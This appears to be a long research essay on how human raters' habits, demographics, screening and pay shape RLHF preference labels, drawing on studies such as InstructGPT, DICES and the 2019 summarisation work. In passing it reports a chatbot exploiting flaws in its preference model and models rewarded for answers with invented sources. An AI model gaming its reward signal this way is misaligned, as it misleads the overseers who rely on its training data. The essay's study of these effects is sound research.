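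There is older evidence that models learn individual annotators' habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the examples alone. They often did worse on examples by workers missing from the training data. The researchers therefore recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

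This result applies only partly to preference labels. The workers in the 2019 datasets wrote text, which carries many traces of its author, while someone who only compares two answers records a single choice. Anthropic's data are closer to the 2019 case than most of InstructGPT's, because Anthropic's workers wrote one side of every conversation.

OpenAI tested its own reward models for the same problem and found a modest effect. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups with similar amounts of data, trained a reward model on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by unseen raters. (An appendix swaps the two figures, but the main text describes the result for unseen raters as a small decrease.) The gap is larger than the stated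 margins of error, so the models learned something specific to their raters, but most of what they learned carried over to new ones. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a reward model predicted an unseen rater's choices almost as well as another contractor's choices would have.

The experiment split about 40 contractors into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them, or about 32 people. It is therefore weak evidence about a reward model trained on five people. It also can't detect a habit that all five groups share, such as a preference for hedging that came from their shared instructions. A shared habit makes the unseen raters easier to predict, so the result looks better.

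Ouyang and colleagues also hired held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did, which is decent evidence that the model's outputs did not suit only the contractors who trained it. The held-out raters had not taken the screening test either, which removes one possible shared cause. But they came from the same vendors, so the two groups may well have had similar backgrounds and working habits.

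The comparison was also easy. GPT-3 answered the question about the cannonball and the pumpkin by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Almost anyone would prefer InstructGPT's long, hedged answer, whatever they think of hedging. OpenAI would have had to show the held-out raters a hedged answer next to a good direct one to find out whether the contractors' preference for caution was unique to them.

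Anthropic's evidence about its preference models, its name for reward models, is less direct. Bai and colleagues found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons. The largest preference model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often. This would be expected if training on many choices cancels out individual mistakes, but Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

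In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to score well on one preference model and checked its answers with the other. After about 150,000 training samples the two scores drifted apart, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit flaws specific to the preference model used to train it. But they describe splitting the dataset, not the workforce. If the same prolific workers contributed to both halves, both preference models would have learned those workers' habits, and exploiting those habits would not have made the scores diverge.

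Ganguli and colleagues checked whether a few prolific or unusually skilled workers had driven their main results, which compared how well different models resisted attack. They fitted a statistical model that gave each worker an individual baseline and accounted for the worker's platform and how harmful the attack's stated aim was. The differences between models remained, which is good evidence for those comparisons. This result isn't surprising, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random, so a worker who calls every attack a success would do so for all the models.

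An individual baseline can't correct for a bias that favours one kind of model, such as a tendency to treat evasive replies as harmless. The check also doesn't show that the labels were right. Ganguli and colleagues measured an attack's success by the worker's own rating and by a score from a preference model trained on red-team workers' choices. If the workers shared a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful, that mistake could have affected both measures.

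## Does a demographically skewed pool produce skewed labels?

The raters who labeled the best-documented datasets were not representative of the people who use the models trained on them. For example, most of those who answered surveys were university graduates. An unrepresentative pool skews the labels only if people outside it would have judged the same items differently.

Suppose that 10 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B would call a chatbot reply harmful. Group B makes up 60 percent of the chatbot's users and group A the rest, so 58 percent of users would call the reply harmful. But 90 percent of the developer's raters come from group A, so only 18 percent of the rater pool would call it harmful. A majority of five raters drawn at random from this pool would vote "safe" 95.6 percent of the time, and a majority of twenty-five would do so more than 99.9 percent of the time. Two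 raters from the pool would agree 70 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two random users. The skewed pool's labels therefore look less noisy, and adding raters from it increases confidence in a label that most users would reject.

The size of the skew is a product of two differences:

pool's rate − users' rate = (A's share of pool − A's share of users) × (A's rate − B's rate)

In the example this is 0.5 × (−0.8), or −0.4, which is the drop from 58 to 18 percent. A lopsided pool does little damage if the groups nearly agree. Since rater pools are often very lopsided, a lot depends on how far apart real groups are. (Whether the skew is an error depends on whose judgment the developer wants.)

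### Group differences in safety labels

Most datasets have too few labels per item to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having 123 US raters label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, and later dropped 19 raters for careless work. Raters in the United States and India gave another 990 conversations 60 to 70 labels each.

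In one of the 350 conversations, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 percent of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. At those rates, 39 percent of a pool that was nine-tenths White and one-tenth Black would call it unsafe, compared with 53 percent of an evenly split pool. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

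The pattern was much less clear across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone when they held the other traits fixed, but they did find effects for combinations of the two. East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men to do so. Age also had an effect, but the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other on whether older raters were more or less likely to call a conversation unsafe.

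The statistical model's general predictors, as opposed to individual raters and conversations, accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in labels. These predictors included the phase of data collection as well as demographics, so the figure does not measure the effect of demographics alone. Phase was associated with the largest differences. The phases had different raters, and the last one also had different conversations.

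*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses the 350 conversations to compare how much members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders. It divides the first figure by the second, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they do with outsiders. White men had the highest ratio, 1.26, because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The ratios for groups defined by age alone or gender alone did not differ significantly from chance.

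Agreement was low even within the cohesive groups. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 among White men and 0.24 among Latina women, the highest of any group. Raters in a pool of only White men would therefore still disagree a great deal, and nobody could tell from their disagreement that the pool was skewed.

### Newer evidence from images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, ran a larger experiment with AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompts, each paired with the image generated from it. Raters from at least 20 of the 30 groups scored each pair for harm on a five-point scale.

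The average differences between groups were small. A woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age band compared with the oldest. The probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image. People from different groups apparently know something about each other's reactions, so a developer may get less skew by asking about harm to others.

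Small differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety review 100 times, each time drawing five scores per image from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5 or 6 percent) that the rest of the pool passed. White raters tended to pass 17 that the others flagged. The researchers had favoured images that split trained raters, so such disagreements would probably be less common in a typical batch.

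### Offensiveness, beliefs and the use of scales

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 raters to match the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks. In one, 262 raters scored the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. On average, Black raters scored the same comment 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. Men and women did not differ significantly.

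These gaps do not change a dataset's average much. By the formula for pool skew, an all-White pool would score comments about 0.04 points lower than a pool that was 13 percent Black and otherwise White. Part of the gap may reflect how people use a scale rather than what offends them. Black raters also gave higher politeness scores than White raters to the same emails, and a general preference for higher numbers would produce both results.

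Raters' backgrounds also affected their scores on reading-comprehension questions, which have right answers. Raters with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than those who had finished only high school. A pool with little formal education might therefore share some mistakes as well as opinions.

Raters' beliefs can affect their labels far more than their ethnicity does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and answer questionnaires about their attitudes. Some of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Black raters found them slightly more offensive than White raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they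 rated the posts.

Racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation in raters' offensiveness scores (the square of the correlation). Race accounts for about 1 percent, partly because only 13 percent of the raters were Black. A developer could therefore balance a pool by race and still leave it badly skewed in the attitudes that affect the labels. Sap and colleagues note that some builders of hate-speech datasets have deliberately chosen raters with liberal views.

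The researchers also ran a second experiment that was closer to ordinary labelling, with six raters for each of 571 posts. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less offensive, but the association was weaker. The results also depended on the type of post. In the first experiment, White and Black raters did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected a difference.

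### Do finished datasets match the people who labelled them?

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared the existing labels in two datasets, one about socially acceptable behaviour and one about hate speech, with new labels from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers relabelled 300 items from each dataset. In most cases, the original labels best matched those of White, college-educated people from English-speaking countries, and the original raters had similar backgrounds. In the dataset about acceptable behaviour, the correlation with the original labels was 0.73 for White volunteers and 0.61 for Black volunteers.

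For White and Black volunteers, this apparent skew could be entirely a result of sample size. White volunteers supplied about ten labels per item, and Black volunteers one or two. An average of ten labels contains less noise than an average of two, so it will correlate better with almost anything. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the average's reliability. When reliability is estimated from the agreement that Santy and colleagues report within each group, the corrected correlation is about 0.75 for both.

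Unequal numbers of ratings also affect a finding from POPQUORN. Pei and Jurgens compared their offensiveness scores with those in the dataset the comments came from. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they inferred that White people had probably made most of the original labels. But each comment had about seven ratings from White raters and roughly one from a Black rater. Even if Black and White raters had held identical views, the extra noise from having fewer ratings would have lowered the correlation for Black raters to about 0.4.

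### How the choice of participants changes the preferred model

For preference labels, a further question is whether a different pool would pick a different model. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models about subjects the participants chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so shared guidelines cannot explain the results.

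The ranking of the models depended on where the participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences were probably due to chance, because when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, the top ten models became hard to separate.

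A second experiment tested pool skew more directly. The researchers drew small panels from a US sample designed to match the census, selected the model each panel scored highest on average, and measured how well everyone else liked it. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by 100 people of both sexes. Panels of 100 white people chose slightly better models than mixed panels did for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white. Most of the US population is white, so an average over everyone can hide a worse result for a minority.

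Panels of 10 or 20 people drawn from the full sample were also more likely than panels of 100 to choose a poorly liked model. Even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others, so no panel's choice could have pleased everyone.

Participants also differed in what they asked about. Older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. When raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's workers did, a skewed pool can skew the questions in a dataset as well as the answers. The data used to train a reward model would then contain few examples of subjects that the missing groups care about.

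### Why demographics predict individual labels so poorly

If groups differ, knowing a rater's group should help predict that rater's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, about 22 labels per person. They started with a model that learned each rater's habits from that rater's own labels, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained a third version with people randomly shuffled among the groups.

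Information about demographic groups made no significant difference to the model's score. For women's labels, its macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, was 62.2 out of 100 without group information, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour describes each of its members.

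This is good evidence that a person's group adds little once you have about twenty of their labels. It is weaker evidence about what a developer could learn from demographics alone, because a person's labels may already reflect what you would have learned from their group. Orlikowski and colleagues did not model ethnicity, for which DIVE and POPQUORN found some of their larger gaps. The comments in their data also covered toxicity in general, not attacks on the groups being compared.

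A 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski and others, *Beyond Demographics*, supports the same conclusion. They trained large language models to predict individual labels from demographic descriptions in five tasks. The predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. The models learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, studied a related question: whether a rater's label would match that of one of two AI models. They used about 220,000 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Gender and ethnicity explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the share of variation explained) of 0.015. Adding item difficulty, the rater's sensitivity and the rater's agreement with their own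 group raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213.

The comparison between 0.015 and 0.213 is somewhat biased against demographics, because Alipour and colleagues calculated sensitivity and agreement from the same labels they were trying to match. The low figure for gender and ethnicity is still informative by itself.

Two groups can differ on average even when group membership poorly predicts an individual's score. In DIVE, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, their averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, ethnicity would then explain about 1.5 percent of the variance in scores, so knowing a person's ethnicity would hardly improve a guess about their score.

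Averaging over many raters cancels out personal differences but not the gap between the groups. With 1,000 independent raters from each group, the typical chance error in the difference between the two averages is less than a fifth of the gap. A researcher with that many raters would easily detect the gap, even though it is useless for predicting any one rater's labels.

Demographic skew therefore usually moves average labels only slightly. Suppose a group makes up 90 percent of the pool but 60 percent of the users, and its average rating differs from everyone else's by a quarter of a standard deviation. The overall average then shifts by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 standard deviations. Few labels would change, and most of those would be on borderline items.

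On some items, though, such as the lynching-tree conversation, the gap may be many times its average size, and these are often the items where safety labels matter most. A small shift can also matter if it always favours the same kind of answer, because a reward model can learn it. If the relevant trait is a belief that nobody recorded, a pool may be far more skewed than its demographic table shows.

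### Did tuned models move towards their raters' opinions?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a pool's opinions can carry over to a finished model. It compared nine language models' answers to about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The paper notes that this second set of groups resembles the InstructGPT contractors.

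That resemblance is weak, because few of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American, and the survey did not cover their politics, religion or income. The tuned models had also learned from example answers and from labels made under OpenAI's guidelines. An instruction to avoid denigrating protected groups could make a model sound more liberal regardless of who applied it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) later challenged the measurement itself in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave US census questions to dozens of models and found that the models' choices depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. How closely a model seemed to match a group depended mainly on how evenly the group's answers were spread, regardless of how the model had been trained. This gives another reason why a model might seem to share a group's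 opinions, but it does not refute the earlier 2023 result, which came from different questions.

Research on offensive language is also inconclusive. In a pilot test, Sap and colleagues compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with raters' judgments of how racist the anti-Black posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the judgments of raters high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Alipour and colleagues found that two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, matched women's labels better in four datasets and men's in the fifth. The models matched White raters more closely than Black raters in every dataset where the researchers could test this, and no other ethnic difference was as consistent. Because the models come from different companies, OpenAI and Google, a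 shared cause, such as similar training text from the internet, is at least as plausible as a peculiarity of one company's raters.

Isolating the pool's effect requires training otherwise identical models on labels from different people. Ali and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and tuned models separately on the preferences of different social groups, and the resulting models behaved differently. This is better evidence that a pool can shape a model than any comparison of commercial models with opinion surveys, but it doesn't show how much the pools behind those commercial models affected them.

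Training and guidelines may well matter more than demographics. In the DICES data, the safety experts who write Google's rater guidelines disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. In DIVE, by contrast, policy-trained raters missed many images that the diverse pool considered harmful, especially in the bias category. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' demographics, so they could not tell whether the policy or the raters' backgrounds caused the misses.

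### Is "delve" a trace of raters' regional English?

ChatGPT became notorious for overusing certain words, especially "delve". In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the habit might come from raters. AI companies outsource feedback work to African countries, and "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, so raters might have rewarded answers that sounded like their own formal writing. The idea is plausible, but Hern based it on the word being common in places where companies hire, and he had no preference labels from different regions to compare.

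In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words that language models had probably made more common in scientific abstracts and examined several possible causes. Their tests of models were consistent with a role for human feedback. However, when they asked people to judge texts containing the words, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the others, which complicates any theory based on that word.

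In a second paper from 2025, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward simulated preference labeling. Participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words language models overuse. Human feedback therefore likely contributes to the overuse, but the result does not show that raters' regional English is the reason. People in many countries may pick the more formal of two texts when they have little time and both seem accurate.

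The African explanation for "delve" does not fit what is known about OpenAI's early raters especially well, since most of the InstructGPT contractors lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. ChatGPT's later raters may have been different. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers, under the same guidelines, to raters in Nigeria, Britain, the United States and the Philippines. Even if the Nigerian raters chose answers containing "delve" more often, the models could have picked up the word another way, such as from the contractors' example answers.

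## How do screening, training and pay make raters alike?

Raters from different countries and generations can still pick up the same habits, because the company that hires them prepares them all the same way. Preparation usually involves a qualification test, worked examples, gold questions, feedback, the removal of outliers and a shared chat for questions. A large labelling project could hardly skip all of these steps, because they teach raters the task. But they also spread the judgment of a few people, usually the developer's researchers or some senior raters, to everyone else, so the whole pool may repeat those people's mistakes.

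### Recruitment and the qualification test

Recruitment limits who can join, though it doesn't pass anyone's judgment on to the raters. A vendor that advertises on one website at one rate of pay gets people who use that site and will accept that rate. The qualification test then narrows the group further. InstructGPT's test is the best documented.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who would notice sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and they selected candidates on four criteria. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and outputs for sensitivity and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They also ranked several outputs by overall quality and measured how well each candidate's rankings agreed with their own. They had candidates write answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and graded the answers from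 1 to 7. Finally, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to assemble a team that covered many areas.

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75 percent agreement on both sensitivity and rankings and at an average grade of 6. The question about cultural groups favoured variety in the team, but the other three criteria favoured people who judged or wrote as the researchers wanted. A candidate who disagreed with the researchers on a third of the items was likely to fail, and the researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether that candidate was careless or had a considered view.

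A made-up test shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose half of the candidates prefer hedged answers and half prefer direct ones, while the researchers prefer hedged ones. The test has 20 questions, five of which compare a hedged answer with a direct one. On the other 15, every candidate matches the researchers 80 percent of the time. If passing takes 15 matches, about 94 percent of the candidates who prefer hedged answers pass, and fewer than 4 percent of the others do. As a result, 96 percent of the raters who pass prefer hedged answers.

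If only one of the 20 comparisons involved hedging, the share would be 55 percent. A qualification test therefore passes on the researchers' tastes mainly in the areas it covers heavily, which for InstructGPT would be sensitive content.

The held-out raters, who never took the test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened contractors. OpenAI evidently didn't need the test to get this much agreement. The comparison is only a partial check, but it shows no sign that the test made the contractors unusually uniform in their everyday rankings.

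But the two groups' agreement rates are only loosely comparable, because Ouyang and colleagues don't say that the groups judged the same outputs, and agreement depends a lot on how hard the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that even researchers agreed with one another only about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent on the easiest. That difference is about three times the gap between the two groups of InstructGPT raters. The overall figures also don't show whether the screened contractors had become more alike in how they handled sensitive content, and the held-out raters' higher agreement doesn't mean that they were more accurate.

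### Worked examples and gold questions

After the test, raters see worked examples. In 2019 OpenAI hired the vendor Scale AI to label short continuations of stories and summaries of texts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described the task to Scale with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The instructions were a few lines long, and the researchers acknowledge that for the story tasks these did not fully define the task, because raters also learned from the examples. The examples could therefore pass on preferences that the researchers never wrote down or never noticed they had.

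Scale first taught the task to a small number of trusted raters. These raters labelled many items, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed as gold questions. It mixed these into the work of its freelancers, who at first could not tell them from ordinary items. Software tracked how well each freelancer did, set how often to retest them, and filtered out those who did badly. Sometimes Scale also checked the work against a few labels from OpenAI's researchers.

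The freelancers therefore had to match what the trusted raters agreed on, which was not necessarily what the researchers wanted. Agreement is a poor way to choose gold questions if the trusted raters share a shortcut. The shortcut would make them agree on some items, those items would become gold questions, and a freelancer who read more carefully would be marked wrong on some of them. Enough of these marks would remove the careful freelancer from the pool.

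Raters can also all learn the same way to pass gold questions. Ziegler and colleagues originally asked for scores from 1 to 10, but if most scores were 7s and 8s, a rater could pass the filter with a simple strategy. They switched to having raters pick the best of several texts. But the gold questions used text from the original model, so as training changed the model's writing, an observant rater could have learned to recognise them and make an effort only on those.

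### Feedback, outliers and the chat room

Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters much more closely in a later summarisation project. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

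Feedback continued after training. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters. Raters discussed difficult comparisons in a common chat room and could attend office hours or video-call a researcher. The lowest performers were fired. A rater's choice on a difficult item might therefore reflect the researchers' explanations, other raters' opinions in the chat, and the knowledge that people who disagreed too often lost their jobs.

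The researchers agreed 65 to 80 percent of the time, depending on difficulty, but about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase must come from people pointing out things that others had missed, which makes labels better, and some may come from people deferring to a colleague. Either way, two labels given after a discussion are closer to one joint judgment than to two separate ones, so a formula that treats them as independent will overstate how much information they provide.

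Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labels of workers who agreed less with others, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. Those labels apparently contained enough information to be worth keeping. If anything, the test was biased towards removing them, because the labels used to measure accuracy came from the same supervised project.

### The raters who rewarded copying

The 2019 project is the clearest documented case of a whole pool rewarding something the developer had not asked for. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. A rater saw a text with four summaries and picked the best. The largest experiments used 60,000 such choices for each kind of text. The researchers told raters to choose summaries that were useful, made sense on their own and stated the important points accurately.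 They also told raters to penalise anything that did not appear in the original, but did not mention copying.

The finished models mostly copied sentences from the texts they were summarizing, though they had learned to skip greetings and other preambles. To evaluate the models, OpenAI showed summaries of 1,024 texts of each kind to three raters at a time and took a majority vote.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
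|---|---|---|
| How often the model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Majority preferred the model's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Majority preferred the text's first three sentences to a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Majority preferred the text's first three sentences to the model's summary | 55% | 60% |
| Model summaries that the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

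In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, which take no skill to produce, to the output of a model trained on 60,000 of their choices. Taking a majority vote did not correct this. The raters who judged the finished models also came from Scale and followed the same instructions as those who had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that a model has learned to produce what its raters like.

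One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Before any training on human choices, the model copied occasionally, and when it did, its summaries were true, so raters rewarded them. The researchers' check supports this. A model trained on human-written summaries instead was accurate on only 8 of 30 Reddit posts and 19 of 30 news articles, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. If this explanation is right, the raters followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

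Raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this was because some raters were mainly checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the original. This is much quicker than judging whether a summary covers the important points, so raters who do it can finish more work. The researchers blamed their failure to catch this on collecting labels while the model trained, which required a very fast turnaround. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

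Agreement rates fit the idea of a shared shortcut. On the Reddit task, two raters picked the same summary out of four 46 percent of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so only 38 percent of the time. Two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time, and chance would give 25. If raters had been applying the researchers' standard and slipping at random, they would have matched the researchers more often than one another, since the researchers slipped less. This is what happened when the task was to pick the happiest continuation of a story, where the figures were 44 percent with researchers and 38 percent with other raters. On Reddit posts the order was reversed, as it would be if the raters had a standard of their own. The evidence isn't strong, because it rests on 100 items and the researcher figure has a margin of 5 points either way. (The paper's main text also gives 38 and 46 percent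 as the agreement between researchers and raters on the two tasks, which in the appendix is the agreement among raters.)

Some of this may not have been error. In the later project, Stiennon and colleagues' closely supervised raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The human-written summaries began as bullet points and may not have been very good.

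On Reddit posts, unlike news articles, simple copying did poorly in the 2020 evaluations, though a year earlier raters had preferred it to human-written summaries 97 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had also selected the posts more carefully and restricted the length of the summaries, so better supervision may not fully explain the change. Still, the Reddit results are better evidence than the news results that the 2019 raters shared a bad habit, and the news results probably overstate it.

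It isn't known how the raters picked up the habit of checking for copied text. The trusted raters may have had it first and passed it on through the gold questions, or hundreds of freelancers may each have discovered that it saves time. Ziegler and colleagues do not report what the trusted raters did, and the labels would look the same in either case.

### What closer supervision changed

The design of the 2020 project would have made the shortcut less attractive. OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This step was meant to expose ambiguous wording, but it also prevented raters from starting with a search for copied sentences.

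On the comparisons with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent. Raters were now choosing between two summaries, so chance agreement would be 50 percent and these figures aren't comparable with those from 2019. Raters and researchers no longer had the different ideas of quality that Ziegler and colleagues had identified.

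Close supervision did so by making the researchers' idea of a good summary the standard. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and explain that they hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. If the researchers had a blind spot, close supervision would have spread it through the pool more thoroughly than Scale's gold questions could, and the 77 percent agreement rate would have gone up.

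The project's combined labels show a hint of correlated error. On items that several raters had labelled, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed 77 percent of the time. If three raters were each right 72 percent of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right 81 percent of the time, so voting delivered a little over half of the expected gain. Shared habits may be one reason, but some comparisons are also harder than others for everyone, and mistakes in the researchers' own labels limit how well any vote can match them.

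### Links that nobody clicked

Raters in a pool can share a shortcut even when nobody trains them closely. Anthropic's approach in 2022 was almost the opposite of OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not remove anyone for disagreeing with others. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They invited the selected workers to a Slack channel, but mainly to hear about problems and make sure the pay was fair.

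Anthropic had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. The workers still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, but they say a dead link is probably one of the easiest lies to expose.

A link makes an answer look well sourced, and testing it takes time. Many raters could independently decide not to test links, and their labels would then be wrong in the same direction even if no trainer or senior rater had misled them. Bai and colleagues don't say how often this happened or whether the answers with dead links were otherwise worse, so the size of the effect is unknown.

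The preference models' most confident mistakes look similar. In one test question, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it says it has searched the web, names a government website, and gives the wrong number of electoral votes needed to win. The preference models strongly favoured the second answer. One would expect this from training on the choices of people who don't check sources, but the models may just have handled unfamiliar text badly, since Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers by hand and the models had been trained only on machine-written ones.

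### Time, training and pay now

Shortcuts are more tempting when people are short of time or don't know how to do the task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a trade union and an advocacy group, suggests that both problems are common. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Unpaid waiting gives workers a reason to hurry when tasks arrive.

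Workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer the union's survey, and the survey did not examine any labels. It shows that the conditions for shared shortcuts exist, but not how often raters take them. Limited training also lowers correlation by giving trainers less opportunity to pass on personal opinions, but raises it by leaving raters to fall back on whatever is quick and looks right.

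Some of the work has moved to marketplaces for experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for companies including OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, lists Surge AI as offering $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, while another platform offered $24 for the same category. Experts should be less likely than other raters to miss a factual mistake in their own field, but they can still be badly prepared for the work.

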